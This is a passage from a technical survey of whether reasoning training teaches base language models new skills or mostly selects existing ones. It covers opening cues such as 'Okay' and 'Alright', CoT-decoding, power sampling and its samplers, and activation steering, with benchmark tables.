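The second study's weightings were mild as well. Without them, a token drawn at probability 0.2 gets a gradient 80 times as large as one drawn at 0.99. Favouring low-probability tokens raises that ratio to about 93, and favouring high-probability tokens lowers it to about 74. Unlikely tokens still dominate the gradient in both cases, so the experiment barely tests the effect of removing that dominance. A run with random weights of the same size would show whether the choice of tokens contributed to these gains.

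## Can a different opening or branch make a base model reason?

Most of the gain in the token-replacement experiments came from running a trained model alongside the base model. However, the word "Alright" alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy, so a base model may fail some problems partly because of how it begins. Researchers have tested this by changing which tokens a base model writes, without changing its weights or using a trained model during generation.

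### Branching at the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave base models each question with only "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. Under greedy decoding, the models usually answered without any working and were often wrong. Wang and Zhou then made the model start its response with each of the ten most likely first tokens in turn, and continued each response greedily. Some of the ten responses contained step-by-step working.

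Their method, CoT-decoding (CoT stands for chain of thought), then has to choose one response. It uses the model's confidence in the final answer. If the answer in response $k$ has $n$ tokens, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at the $t$-th of them, the margin is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

One problem asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs only 60% of that. The right answer is $64. Google's PaLM-2 Large gave these responses, among others:

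| Rank of first token | Response | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | A sentence giving $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Works out 16 × 5, subtracts the discount on 8 glasses, gives $64 | 0.994 |

A majority vote would have chosen 60, but the margin picks out the only response of the four with any working. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the results were:

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
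|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| CoT-decoding with ten branches | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| One response, prompt asks for steps | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Majority vote over ten samples, prompt asks for steps | 39.4% | 85.3% |

Ordinary sampling helped little because the models so strongly preferred a direct answer that most samples began in much the same way.

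Worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt can teach the model a method, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the examples. CoT-decoding adds no instructions or examples, so the method in the response must come from the base model. However, PaLM-2 Large did better with one prompted response than with ten CoT-decoding branches.

The margin is also a better indicator of working than of correctness. Wang and Zhou read the responses it selected for the first 100 GSM8K problems, and 88 contained working. Only 72% of the selected answers were right, so at least 16 responses had working but a wrong answer. This makes sense because a model that has just written "80 − 16 = 64" will copy 64 into its answer with near certainty, and it would do the same with a wrong result. Choosing the response with the highest overall probability did worse than greedy decoding, at 37% against 44%,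 which is a bad sign for methods that favour probable responses, such as power sampling.

CoT-decoding helps less when problems need more steps. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips but only from 48% to 55% with four. Correct reasoning appeared among the top branches when a solution needed one or two steps, but was rare when it needed three or more. In their written steps, the models often failed to track which side of the coin was up, and in nested arithmetic they calculated from left to right instead of in the correct order.

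*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that the branches often fall into groups of nearly identical wrong responses. To avoid this, it takes first tokens from more widely spaced ranks, then branches again at the first point where the model's confidence dips.

### Adding a word when the model is about to stop

Some base models fail because they stop too soon. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025) use greedy decoding with one extra rule. The first time the end marker is among the $k$ most likely next tokens, they insert "Well" and let the model continue. They do this only once per response, so the model can still stop later. They set $k$ to 2 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B and to 5 for Mistral-7B.

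Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 50.6% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, and from 7.0% to 34.6% on GSM8K. But about 58% of its original wrong answers on GSM8K were empty, and another 32% made no attempt at the problem. When the model's first choice is the end marker, the rule puts "Well" at the start of the answer, so in most of these failures the inserted word is an opening. Much of the gain therefore comes from getting the model to answer at all.

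The same rule can hurt a model that is already working through the problem. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama scored 48.9% on GSM8K without "Well" and 34.3% with it. Gemma's score fell by almost four points even without such a prompt.

The choice of word mattered a great deal, but not in a way that follows from its meaning. On MultiArith, Llama scored:

| Inserted text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
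| Nothing | 15.6% |
| "Well" | 50.6% |
| "Step" | 44.4% |
| "Let" | 38.3% |
| "Wait" | 21.1% |
| "Keep reasoning." | 12.2% |

The explicit instruction to continue did worse than no insertion. Jin and colleagues chose "Well" because it scored highest on MultiArith, so its gain there is probably somewhat inflated. GSM8K is a fairer test of the word.

### Finding an opening with the base model alone

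In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, starting the base model's response with "Alright" recovered 35% of the RL gain on AIME. Accuracy was 13.2% with "Alright" and 11.6% with the longer opening "Alright, I", a difference that could be noise. Both openings raised pass@16 from 30% to 35%. Decoding the first 100 tokens greedily left accuracy at the base level, so reduced randomness at the start doesn't explain the effect.

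The researchers got "Alright" from the RL-trained model's usual opening. Wang and colleagues, who ran the opening-swap experiment on Olmo-3-7B described earlier, developed a search that needs only the base model:

1. On 30 training problems, find the 20 openings of one or two tokens to which the base model gives the highest average probability.
2. Let the base model write 16 responses to each problem from each opening.
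3. Discard any opening that leaves too many responses without an answer.
4. From the rest, choose the opening whose answers agree most.

They measure agreement by the entropy of the 16 answers, in bits, averaged over the problems. Sixteen identical answers give an entropy of zero, and a 12–4 split gives 0.81 bits. The search does not check whether an answer is right.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". The full stop completes the prompt's last sentence, which ends without one. This opening lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the search selected "Alright" and a comma. Wang and colleagues call such openings cues and use the same cue for every problem in every test.

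Answer agreement turned out to be a good substitute for accuracy. When they tested 500 two-token openings on Olmo-3-7B, the chosen cue came within 1.1 points of the best. The cues also recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning:

| Base model | Test | No cue | With cue | RL-trained model | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
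| Olmo-3-7B | AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | AMC 2023 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 103% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |

For Olmo, the cue recovers all of the gain on MATH-500 but only about half to three fifths on AIME. For Qwen, it recovers roughly all of the gain on every benchmark. But the RL-trained models used for comparison aren't equally strong. Olmo's developers released theirs as a finished model, while Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model themselves for 300 steps, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. Their RL-trained version of Qwen3-4B scored 14.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 23.1% for the one in *What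 RL Brings to Reasoning*. The same improvement from a cue is a larger share of a smaller gain, which probably helps explain why "Alright" recovered only 35% in that study.

The cue made Olmo's responses longer, from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average, but length doesn't account for the improvement. Ten random openings also produced longer responses than no cue, but their accuracy was only 27% to 47%. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, those with the cue were more accurate at cutoffs from 1,000 tokens onwards. Without the cue, Olmo needed a majority vote over nine responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match the accuracy of a single response with it.

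On MATH-500, the cue mostly made Olmo more reliable on problems it could already solve. Pass@16 rose only from 94.0% to 95.4%. On AIME 2024, however, the cue raised Qwen3-14B's pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%, so on harder problems it also helped the model find solutions it would otherwise have missed in sixteen attempts.

Some base models gained little or nothing from a different opening. No opening tested on Llama-3.1-8B raised its MATH-500 accuracy above 2% with the same prompt, and 94% of its responses without a cue contained no answer the grader could extract. The opening "Well" had helped this model on much easier problems, where another language model graded the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, scored 63.3% without a cue and gained at most three points with one. On HumanEval, a programming test, the "Alright" cue lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy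 from 86.3% to 82.6%.

### How much of reinforcement learning is learning the opening?

Reinforcement learning made the same cues more likely. Olmo's probability of starting with its cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and Qwen3-14B's from 0.04 to 0.58. When Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with the cue already in place, accuracy started high and improved little over 300 steps, while accuracy under ordinary training gradually caught up.

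They then edited one weight matrix in each base model so that the model would write the cue about 95% of the time. Accuracy came close to the level reached by forcing the cue, although the edit targeted only the cue. On ordinary web text, the models predicted the next token almost exactly as well as before.

An RL-trained model may learn its opening only for the prompt used in its training. With that prompt, an RL-trained Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500, and adding the cue didn't raise its score. With a differently worded prompt, it scored 54.3%, and a version of the cue raised that to 92.4%. The model could still reason under the second prompt, but it often didn't start in the way that led to reasoning.

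Reinforcement learning does more than change the first word. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the later replacements helped more than "Alright" did. On AIME, the cued Olmo base model also remains clearly behind the trained one. Learning the opening seems to account for most of the gain when the problems are easier or the training is short, and for less of it on hard problems after longer training.

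### Making "Chicken" start a solution

Near the end of Olmo-3's pretraining, in a stage called mid-training, its developers mixed in long solutions written by other reasoning models. "Okay" opens 83% of them. To test whether this explains the cue, Wang and colleagues repeated part of mid-training three times, using 10 billion tokens and changing only certain words in the text. They then measured accuracy on MATH-500 with "Okay" or "Chicken" after the full stop and blank line:

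| Training text | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| The same, with many "Question:" labels replaced by "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

With the original training text, the model might follow the opening "Chicken" with a made-up question about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. After the second edit, it followed "Okay" with an unrelated question and answer. The three runs used the same starting model, data order and settings, so these results are strong evidence that a cue gets its effect from associations in the training text.

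The model seems to have learned that several informal openings, not just "Okay", lead to similar writing. "Hmm" opens only 13 of about 149,000 reasoning texts in the data, yet it raised accuracy to 30.4% with the original text, almost as high as "Okay" did. "Okay" also kept its effect after the first edit, probably because it had already begun to work as a cue in earlier pretraining. Accuracy without any cue also rose after both edits, which remains unexplained.

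Instructions in a prompt can get their effect in the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text. The resulting model scored 16.5% on MATH-500 when prompted with "Think duck duck goose" and 14.9% with "Think step by step". The model trained on the original text scored 6.4% and 12.2% with the same two prompts. So part of a reasoning prompt's effect may come from the training texts in which its words appeared rather than from their meaning.

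### Selecting a kind of document

Like "Alright", "Okay" can't supply a method for any particular problem. What it changes is the kind of text that follows. Olmo-3-7B's responses on MATH-500 differed greatly by opening:

| Opening word | Accuracy | Median length in tokens | Responses with a checking phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 41.5% | 740 | 49% |
| "Okay" | 76.9% | 1,488 | 97% |
| "To" | 56.7% | 368 | 5% |
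| "Answer" | 17.2% | 5 | 1% |
| "Problem" | 6.3% | 722 | 16% |

Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations during these responses with its activations on training documents. "Okay" moved the activations towards those for long reasoning texts, "To" towards those for textbook-style mathematics, and "Answer" towards those for short questions and answers. "Problem" moved them towards those for documents about how to reason, but in one example the model described the steps without carrying them out.

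Opening with "Okay" affects the model's accuracy as well as its style. "Okay" and "To" both lead the model to write out its working, but their accuracy differs by 20 points, so the kind of document the model is continuing affects how well it solves the problem. The opening word selects a way of working that the model has already learned, and the model still has to do the calculations to continue a worked solution correctly on a new problem.

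What "base model" means depends partly on where the model learned to reason. Olmo-3's mid-training data included text from reasoning models such as QwQ, so the model had already received something close to SFT distillation, mixed in with other data. The cue's effect on Olmo-3 is therefore not proof that ordinary web text teaches a model to write long solutions and check them. The cue did help before mid-training, but its advantage grew during that stage. PaLM-2 dates from 2023, before models like DeepSeek-R1 existed, and branching still uncovered its one- and two-step solutions. Ordinary text seems to be enough for such short solutions, but the evidence for long reasoning comes from models that may have seen many examples of it.

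The cue also has to come early. Adding "Okay" at the start of Olmo's first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to between 69% and 71%. Adding it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs, when the model was already writing another kind of response, lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning changes predictions most near the start of a response.

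An opening can affect a response long after the model has written it. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, took the first 200 tokens of solutions by three of DeepSeek's distilled models, replaced only the first token, and had the models continue. In the smallest model, changing "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" cut the average remaining reasoning on GSM8K from 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%.

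The first token mainly affected a small share of later positions. When Liu and colleagues stopped the models from using the first token at those positions, the difference in length between solutions starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%. The first token seems to act as a lasting label for the kind of solution, at least in distilled models. Nobody has yet shown the same mechanism in a base model.

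### Does the choice of cue bring in outside information?

A fixed opening such as "Alright" contains no solutions, but a good opening can still be hard to find. The trained model learned to start with "Alright" through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers over many attempts, and the researchers then took the opening from that model. The 35% recovery rate therefore shows what the base model can do once someone has found a good opening, but not that the opening would have been easy to find without training. Jin and colleagues' result with "Well" has a similar problem, since they used graded answers to choose the word.

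The search by Wang and colleagues mostly avoids this objection. It needs 9,600 responses from the base model (20 openings × 30 problems × 16 attempts) and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, while each of their reinforcement learning runs used 153,600 graded attempts. The researchers still guided the search somewhat by choosing maths problems and requiring a final answer. Agreement would also be harder to measure for an essay, which has no short answer to compare.

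For Qwen3-4B-Base, the search chose "To determine" rather than "Alright". This opening raised MATH-500 accuracy from 54.9% to 71.5%, compared with 75.4% for the model that Wang and colleagues trained from the same base model. During that training, the probability of starting with "To" rose from 0.20 to 0.58. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the same base model was trained with different problems and prompts, and it came to begin consistently with "Alright". So a base model can have more than one useful opening, and the one that reinforcement learning favours depends on the training run.

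## Can sharper sampling from the base model match reasoning training?

A fixed opening changes how a response starts and leaves the rest to ordinary sampling. A broader possibility, called the sharpening hypothesis, is that base models already give good solutions higher probability than bad ones, and that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on responses that were already likely under the base model. Consistent with this, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that the base model gave very high probability per token to most of the solutions that a GRPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote on MATH-500.

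They then tested the idea by sharpening the base model's distribution without training, rewards or a second model. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the distribution, this should produce similar accuracy.

### Sharpening whole responses

Power sampling aims to draw a response $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for the whole response. With $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

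Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ also raises probabilities to the power $\alpha$, but it does so one token at a time and ignores what might follow. Suppose a response can begin with token A (probability 0.4) or token B (0.6). A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally likely ones, so each B response has probability 0.2. With $\alpha = 2$, the chance of starting with A is

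$$\text{low temperature: } \frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 31\% \qquad\quad \text{power distribution: } \frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2} \approx 57\%$$

Low temperature makes A rarer than its original 40%, while the power distribution makes it more common, because A leads to the most likely single response. Karan and Du see the power distribution's effect as a form of planning, since it steers the model away from likely tokens that lead into uncertain text. However, the three B responses might be three wordings of the same correct solution, in which case the power distribution would make that solution less common just because its probability is split among several wordings.

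It also favours short responses, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A 10-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 is about 37 times as likely as a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9. With $\alpha = 4$, this ratio rises to about 1.8 million.

### Sampling by repeated revision

Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, which runs over every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. They set $\alpha = 4$ and divide a maximum of 3,072 tokens into 16 blocks of 192:

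1. The base model extends the text by one block at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program replaces the old version $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the program moves on to the next block.

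Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. Including it corrects for the model proposing some versions more often than others. In the example with A and B, using proposals at temperature 0.5, the program always accepts a move from a B response to the A response but accepts the reverse move only a third of the time. In the long run it spends 57% of its time on A, which is the correct share.

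For a response of 679 tokens, the average on MATH-500, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With a fixed block size, that multiple grows in proportion to the response's length.

Karan and Du compared the results with models trained by GRPO on maths problems:

| Base model | Test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
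| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the GRPO gain for the first model and 86% for the second. But lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, with almost no extra compute. Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, though GRPO training used only maths.

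Power sampling had its largest lead over GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model already tuned to follow instructions, where it scored 73.2% on HumanEval against 13.4% for the GRPO model. That GRPO run had barely improved the model even at maths (from 40.0% to 40.6%), so it is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning can do.

### Faster samplers

Later methods mostly try to reduce the cost. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, write 64 candidate responses in parallel instead of revising one. Every candidate samples at temperature $1/\alpha$, and at each step its weight is multiplied by

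$$\sum_v p(v)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a prediction split evenly between two tokens multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.125, while one that gives a single token probability 0.99 multiplies it by about 0.96. Candidates therefore lose more weight when the model's predictions are uncertain. When the weights become too uneven, the program discards low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.1% with this method in about 1.5 times the usual running time. Metropolis–Hastings took about 18 times as long and scored 74.8%.

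Azizi and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.1% on HumanEval with Power-SMC, compared with 56.1% after GRPO training. But the base model scored 64.0% with ordinary sampling in the same study, so either GRPO made it worse at programming or the GRPO score came from a different test set-up.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep Metropolis–Hastings but change where rewriting starts. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so the new version differs only in detail. They instead start at positions where the base model's entropy has just jumped, which are more likely to be choices between approaches. When they rewrote solutions from the positions with the largest jumps, 63% of the answers were distinct, compared with 47% for the smallest jumps. They adjust the acceptance rule to keep the target distribution the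 same.

On MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues' sampler scored 79.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 73.1% when positions were chosen at random. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 71.9% and 67.4%. The random-position scores are averages over eight runs and are 1.7 and 3.2 points lower than those Karan and Du published for the same method. Zhou and colleagues also tested best-of-N, which generates several independent responses and keeps the most likely one. Given at least as many tokens, best-of-N scored lower than their sampler in 11 of 12 comparisons.

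*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves more time by skipping any block in which the base model is never very uncertain. In the other blocks, the model starts rewriting near uncertain tokens and proposes five new versions at a time. The faster variant ran 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as Metropolis–Hastings on MATH-500 and up to 12.6 times as fast on HumanEval. Its best MATH-500 score, 75.4%, was close to the published 74.8%. The method only approximates the power distribution because it leaves out part of the acceptance correction.

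### Do the samplers reach their target?

In theory, both Metropolis–Hastings and Power-SMC reproduce the power distribution if they run long enough or use enough candidates. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that neither does so with realistic amounts of computation. At high $\alpha$, Metropolis–Hastings rarely accepted a new version unless it was more likely than the old one, so it behaved like a search for likely text. In Power-SMC, within 64 tokens, a handful of the 64 candidates held nearly all the weight, and the likelihood of the final responses hardly depended on $\alpha$.

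To see whether the target mattered, they tried a cruder method. It writes 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. Results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Best-of-N, by average log-probability | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Keep and copy the four most likely | 70.0% | 29.7% |
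| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% |

On MATH-500, the crude method improved on low temperature by nearly as much as Power-SMC did. Plain best-of-N improved on it by a little over half as much. Selecting likely text seems to explain most of the improvement on MATH-500, whether or not the result follows the power distribution. On the science questions, the crude method did worse than low temperature alone.

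Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. As described earlier, training with a reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has an optimum proportional to the starting probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. If the reward is $\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(x)$, that optimum is proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, which is the power distribution. So reinforcement learning would produce the power distribution if it rewarded responses for their likelihood under the starting model instead of their correctness.

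This worked well for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, which reached 78.4% on MATH-500, compared with 75.4% at low temperature and 76.9% with Power-SMC. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6%, below its 46.6% with Power-SMC. The base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short responses, so Talwar and colleagues report no score for it. This collapse would be expected because the power distribution favors short text. The samplers may work on base models partly because they never get close enough to the target distribution to cause it.

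### When likely responses are wrong

Sharpening uses no information about which answers are correct, so it can help only if correct responses tend to be more likely than wrong ones. For a single problem, let $A$ be the accuracy under the power distribution. Differentiating the definition gives

$$\frac{dA}{d\alpha} = A(1-A)\,\bigl(L_{\text{right}} - L_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average values of $\log p(x)$ for right and wrong responses. If wrong responses are more likely on average, increasing $\alpha$ lowers accuracy. And if nearly every response is wrong, $A(1-A)$ is small and sharpening has little effect at first.

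*When are likely answers right?* (2026) finds that probability and correctness are more strongly related on questions that a model already answers well. Sharpening should therefore help more on MATH-500 than on AIME. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises or lowers $\alpha$ for each problem. It has no answer key, so it checks whether the likelier responses are also the ones whose answers match those of other responses.

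Sharpening can also make voting less accurate. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared an ordinary vote over eight model responses to each problem with a vote that weighted each response as the power distribution would. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine tests. In the worst case, a 4B model on olympiad problems, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. Taking the first response alone would have given 21.5%, so in this case the likelier responses were wrong more often.

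Part of the problem is that the power distribution weights each response before the votes for each answer are added up, so three correct solutions with different wordings can lose to one wrong solution that is more likely than any one of them. In one setting, correct answers' average share of the weight rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the strongest wrong answer gained more and moved ahead.

The same $\alpha$ also has very different effects on different problems. With $\alpha = 4$, a gap of 2 nats between two responses' log-probabilities multiplies their relative weight by about 400, while a gap of 20 nats multiplies it by about $10^{26}$, so that a single response decides the vote.

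Yang and colleagues reweighted existing responses instead of drawing new ones from a power sampler. *When are likely answers right?* finds that voting among newly drawn power samples mostly worked better on MATH-500 than voting among ordinary samples. Combining sharpening with voting therefore isn't always harmful.

### A much smaller recovery

The least favourable results come from *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which ran Karan and Du's method on three newly trained pairs of models. On MATH-500, it recovered only 17.7% of the RL gain for Qwen3-4B, 19.2% for Qwen3-8B and 26.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. On AIME, it did not consistently improve accuracy at all:

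| Base model | Test | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Each test has only 30 problems, and greedy decoding ran once, so a three-point difference in the greedy column is one problem. Small rises and falls mean little, but power sampling scored well below the RL-trained model in every row.

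When sharper sampling replaced ordinary sampling, the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Selecting likely text can cause repetition because a predictable loop can score higher than a real argument in a block of the same length.

Much of the conflict with Karan and Du comes from the starting point. They measured the gain from temperature 1, while *What RL Brings to Reasoning* measured it from temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B-Base, so it is possible to put the two sets of MATH-500 results side by side:

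| Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 | Zhou and colleagues | *What RL Brings to Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 58.5% | – |
| Temperature 0.6 | – | 76.0% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 77.3% | – |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| RL-trained model | – | 89.3% |

The two studies agree closely on the sampler's performance. Its improvement over the base model is 19% of the RL gain if the base model is sampled at temperature 0.6, and would be about 68% at temperature 1, using the RL score from the other study. The second figure is rough because the prompts and length limits may differ between the studies, but the choice of baseline clearly affects this percentage more than any disagreement about the sampler does.

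The results also depend on the base model. Karan and Du's method scored 5.8 and 7.8 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.25 for the two Qwen2.5 models, compared with 2.2 points higher for Qwen3-8B in the table. The RL-trained models also differ in how much longer their solutions are than the base model's. Karan and Du's GRPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 671 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 600 for its base model, while the RL-trained Qwen3-4B wrote twice as much as its base model on AIME. There is no reason to expect a method that favours likely text to produce longer solutions of that kind.

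The disagreement about AIME is harder to settle. On the 2026 problems, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 6.4% at temperature 0.25 to 9.5% when rewriting positions were chosen at random and 10.3% when they were chosen using entropy jumps. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were 6.4%, 9.5%, and 13.1%. These are averages over 64 runs, but the main results include no RL-trained model for comparison.

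The length limit may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues allowed 6,144 tokens in blocks of 384, while *What RL Brings to Reasoning* allowed 8,192 tokens in blocks of 512. Both used ten rounds of rewriting per block, so the larger blocks got fewer rounds per token. Running both block sizes on the same problems, with more rounds for the larger blocks, would show how much this difference matters.

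### What a failure of sharpening says about reinforcement learning

Power sampling can fall short of an RL-trained model even if reinforcement learning taught the model nothing new. RLVR rewards correct responses, while sharpening favors responses that are already likely under the base model. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, but each correct solution is less likely than the most common wrong one. Sharpening would push accuracy toward zero, while RLVR could push it toward 100% using only responses that the base model could already produce.

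The openings discussed earlier are a real example. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-14B-Base much more likely to begin with "Alright", a helpful opening it had seldom used. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 would have the opposite effect, because an alternative opening that was ten times as likely as "Alright" would become 10,000 times as likely. The power distribution could still favour "Alright" if the text after it were much more predictable, but a sampler that almost never proposes the word would be unlikely to reach that text.

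The failures on AIME are therefore evidence against the narrow claim that reinforcement learning only amplifies the base model's most likely outputs. They don't rule out the broader claim that it only redistributes probability among solutions the base model can already produce. The evidence is also weaker than it looks because a better sampler might come closer to the target, although the collapse into short responses suggests that even reaching the target exactly wouldn't help a base model.

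Successful sharpening is easier to interpret than successful token replacement. In RL-REPLACE, a trained model supplied some of the tokens and may have contributed some of the reasoning, whereas a power sampler uses only the base model's probabilities. When Qwen3-8B-Base reaches almost 80% on MATH-500 with power sampling, the solutions must therefore have come from the base model. It still scores roughly ten points below the RL-trained model. This gap could come from correct solutions to which the base model assigns low probability, or from solutions that it can hardly produce at all. Pass@k is better suited to distinguishing these two explanations because it counts a correct solution however unlikely it was.

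## Does the base model already contain the reasoning mechanisms?

Two models can produce the same token through different computations, so comparing their outputs can't show whether reasoning training created new mechanisms or led the model to use existing ones. To study this, researchers examine and change a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

Venhoff and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to answer this question, using the steering experiments whose recovery rates were mentioned earlier. In what they call constructive model diffing, they try to rebuild the trained model's performance by adding a few simple parts to the base model, rather than only describing how the two models differ. If this works, the base model must already have had most of what reasoning needs. They revised the study in July 2026, and the new figures differ a good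 deal from those of October 2025.

### Sorting sentences into behaviours

The researchers began with about 430,000 sentences that trained models had written while answering exam questions. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each average by combining at most three directions from a list. Such lists usually have thousands of entries, but the final lists here had only 5 to 15, so each direction represented a broad kind of sentence. Another language model then named each kind from examples. The names for one 32B model include "Problem Decomposition", "Performing Calculations" and "Generating Candidate Answers".

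The categories are fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, an average of 93% of the categories matched between runs. The names are more open to dispute. When a person named 15 categories without seeing the model's labels, their names fully agreed with the model's for 8 categories and partly agreed for 6. Each category also may not correspond to a single reasoning mechanism, because the autoencoder can group similar sentences that different mechanisms produced.

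### One step of steered generation

For each category, the researchers trained one steering vector to add to the base model's activations. They ran the base model on the trained model's solutions and, using only the disagreement positions, adjusted the vector to make the trained model's next token more likely. A second small network learned how strongly to apply the vector at each position.

One step of generation then works like this:

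1. Both models read the text so far.
2. The trained model determines whether to steer. At most positions it doesn't, and the base model writes its own next token.
3. If it does, the autoencoder reads the trained model's activations and picks the strongest category $c$.
4. The small network reads the base model's activation $h$ and sets the strength $\alpha$. The program then replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\,v_c$$

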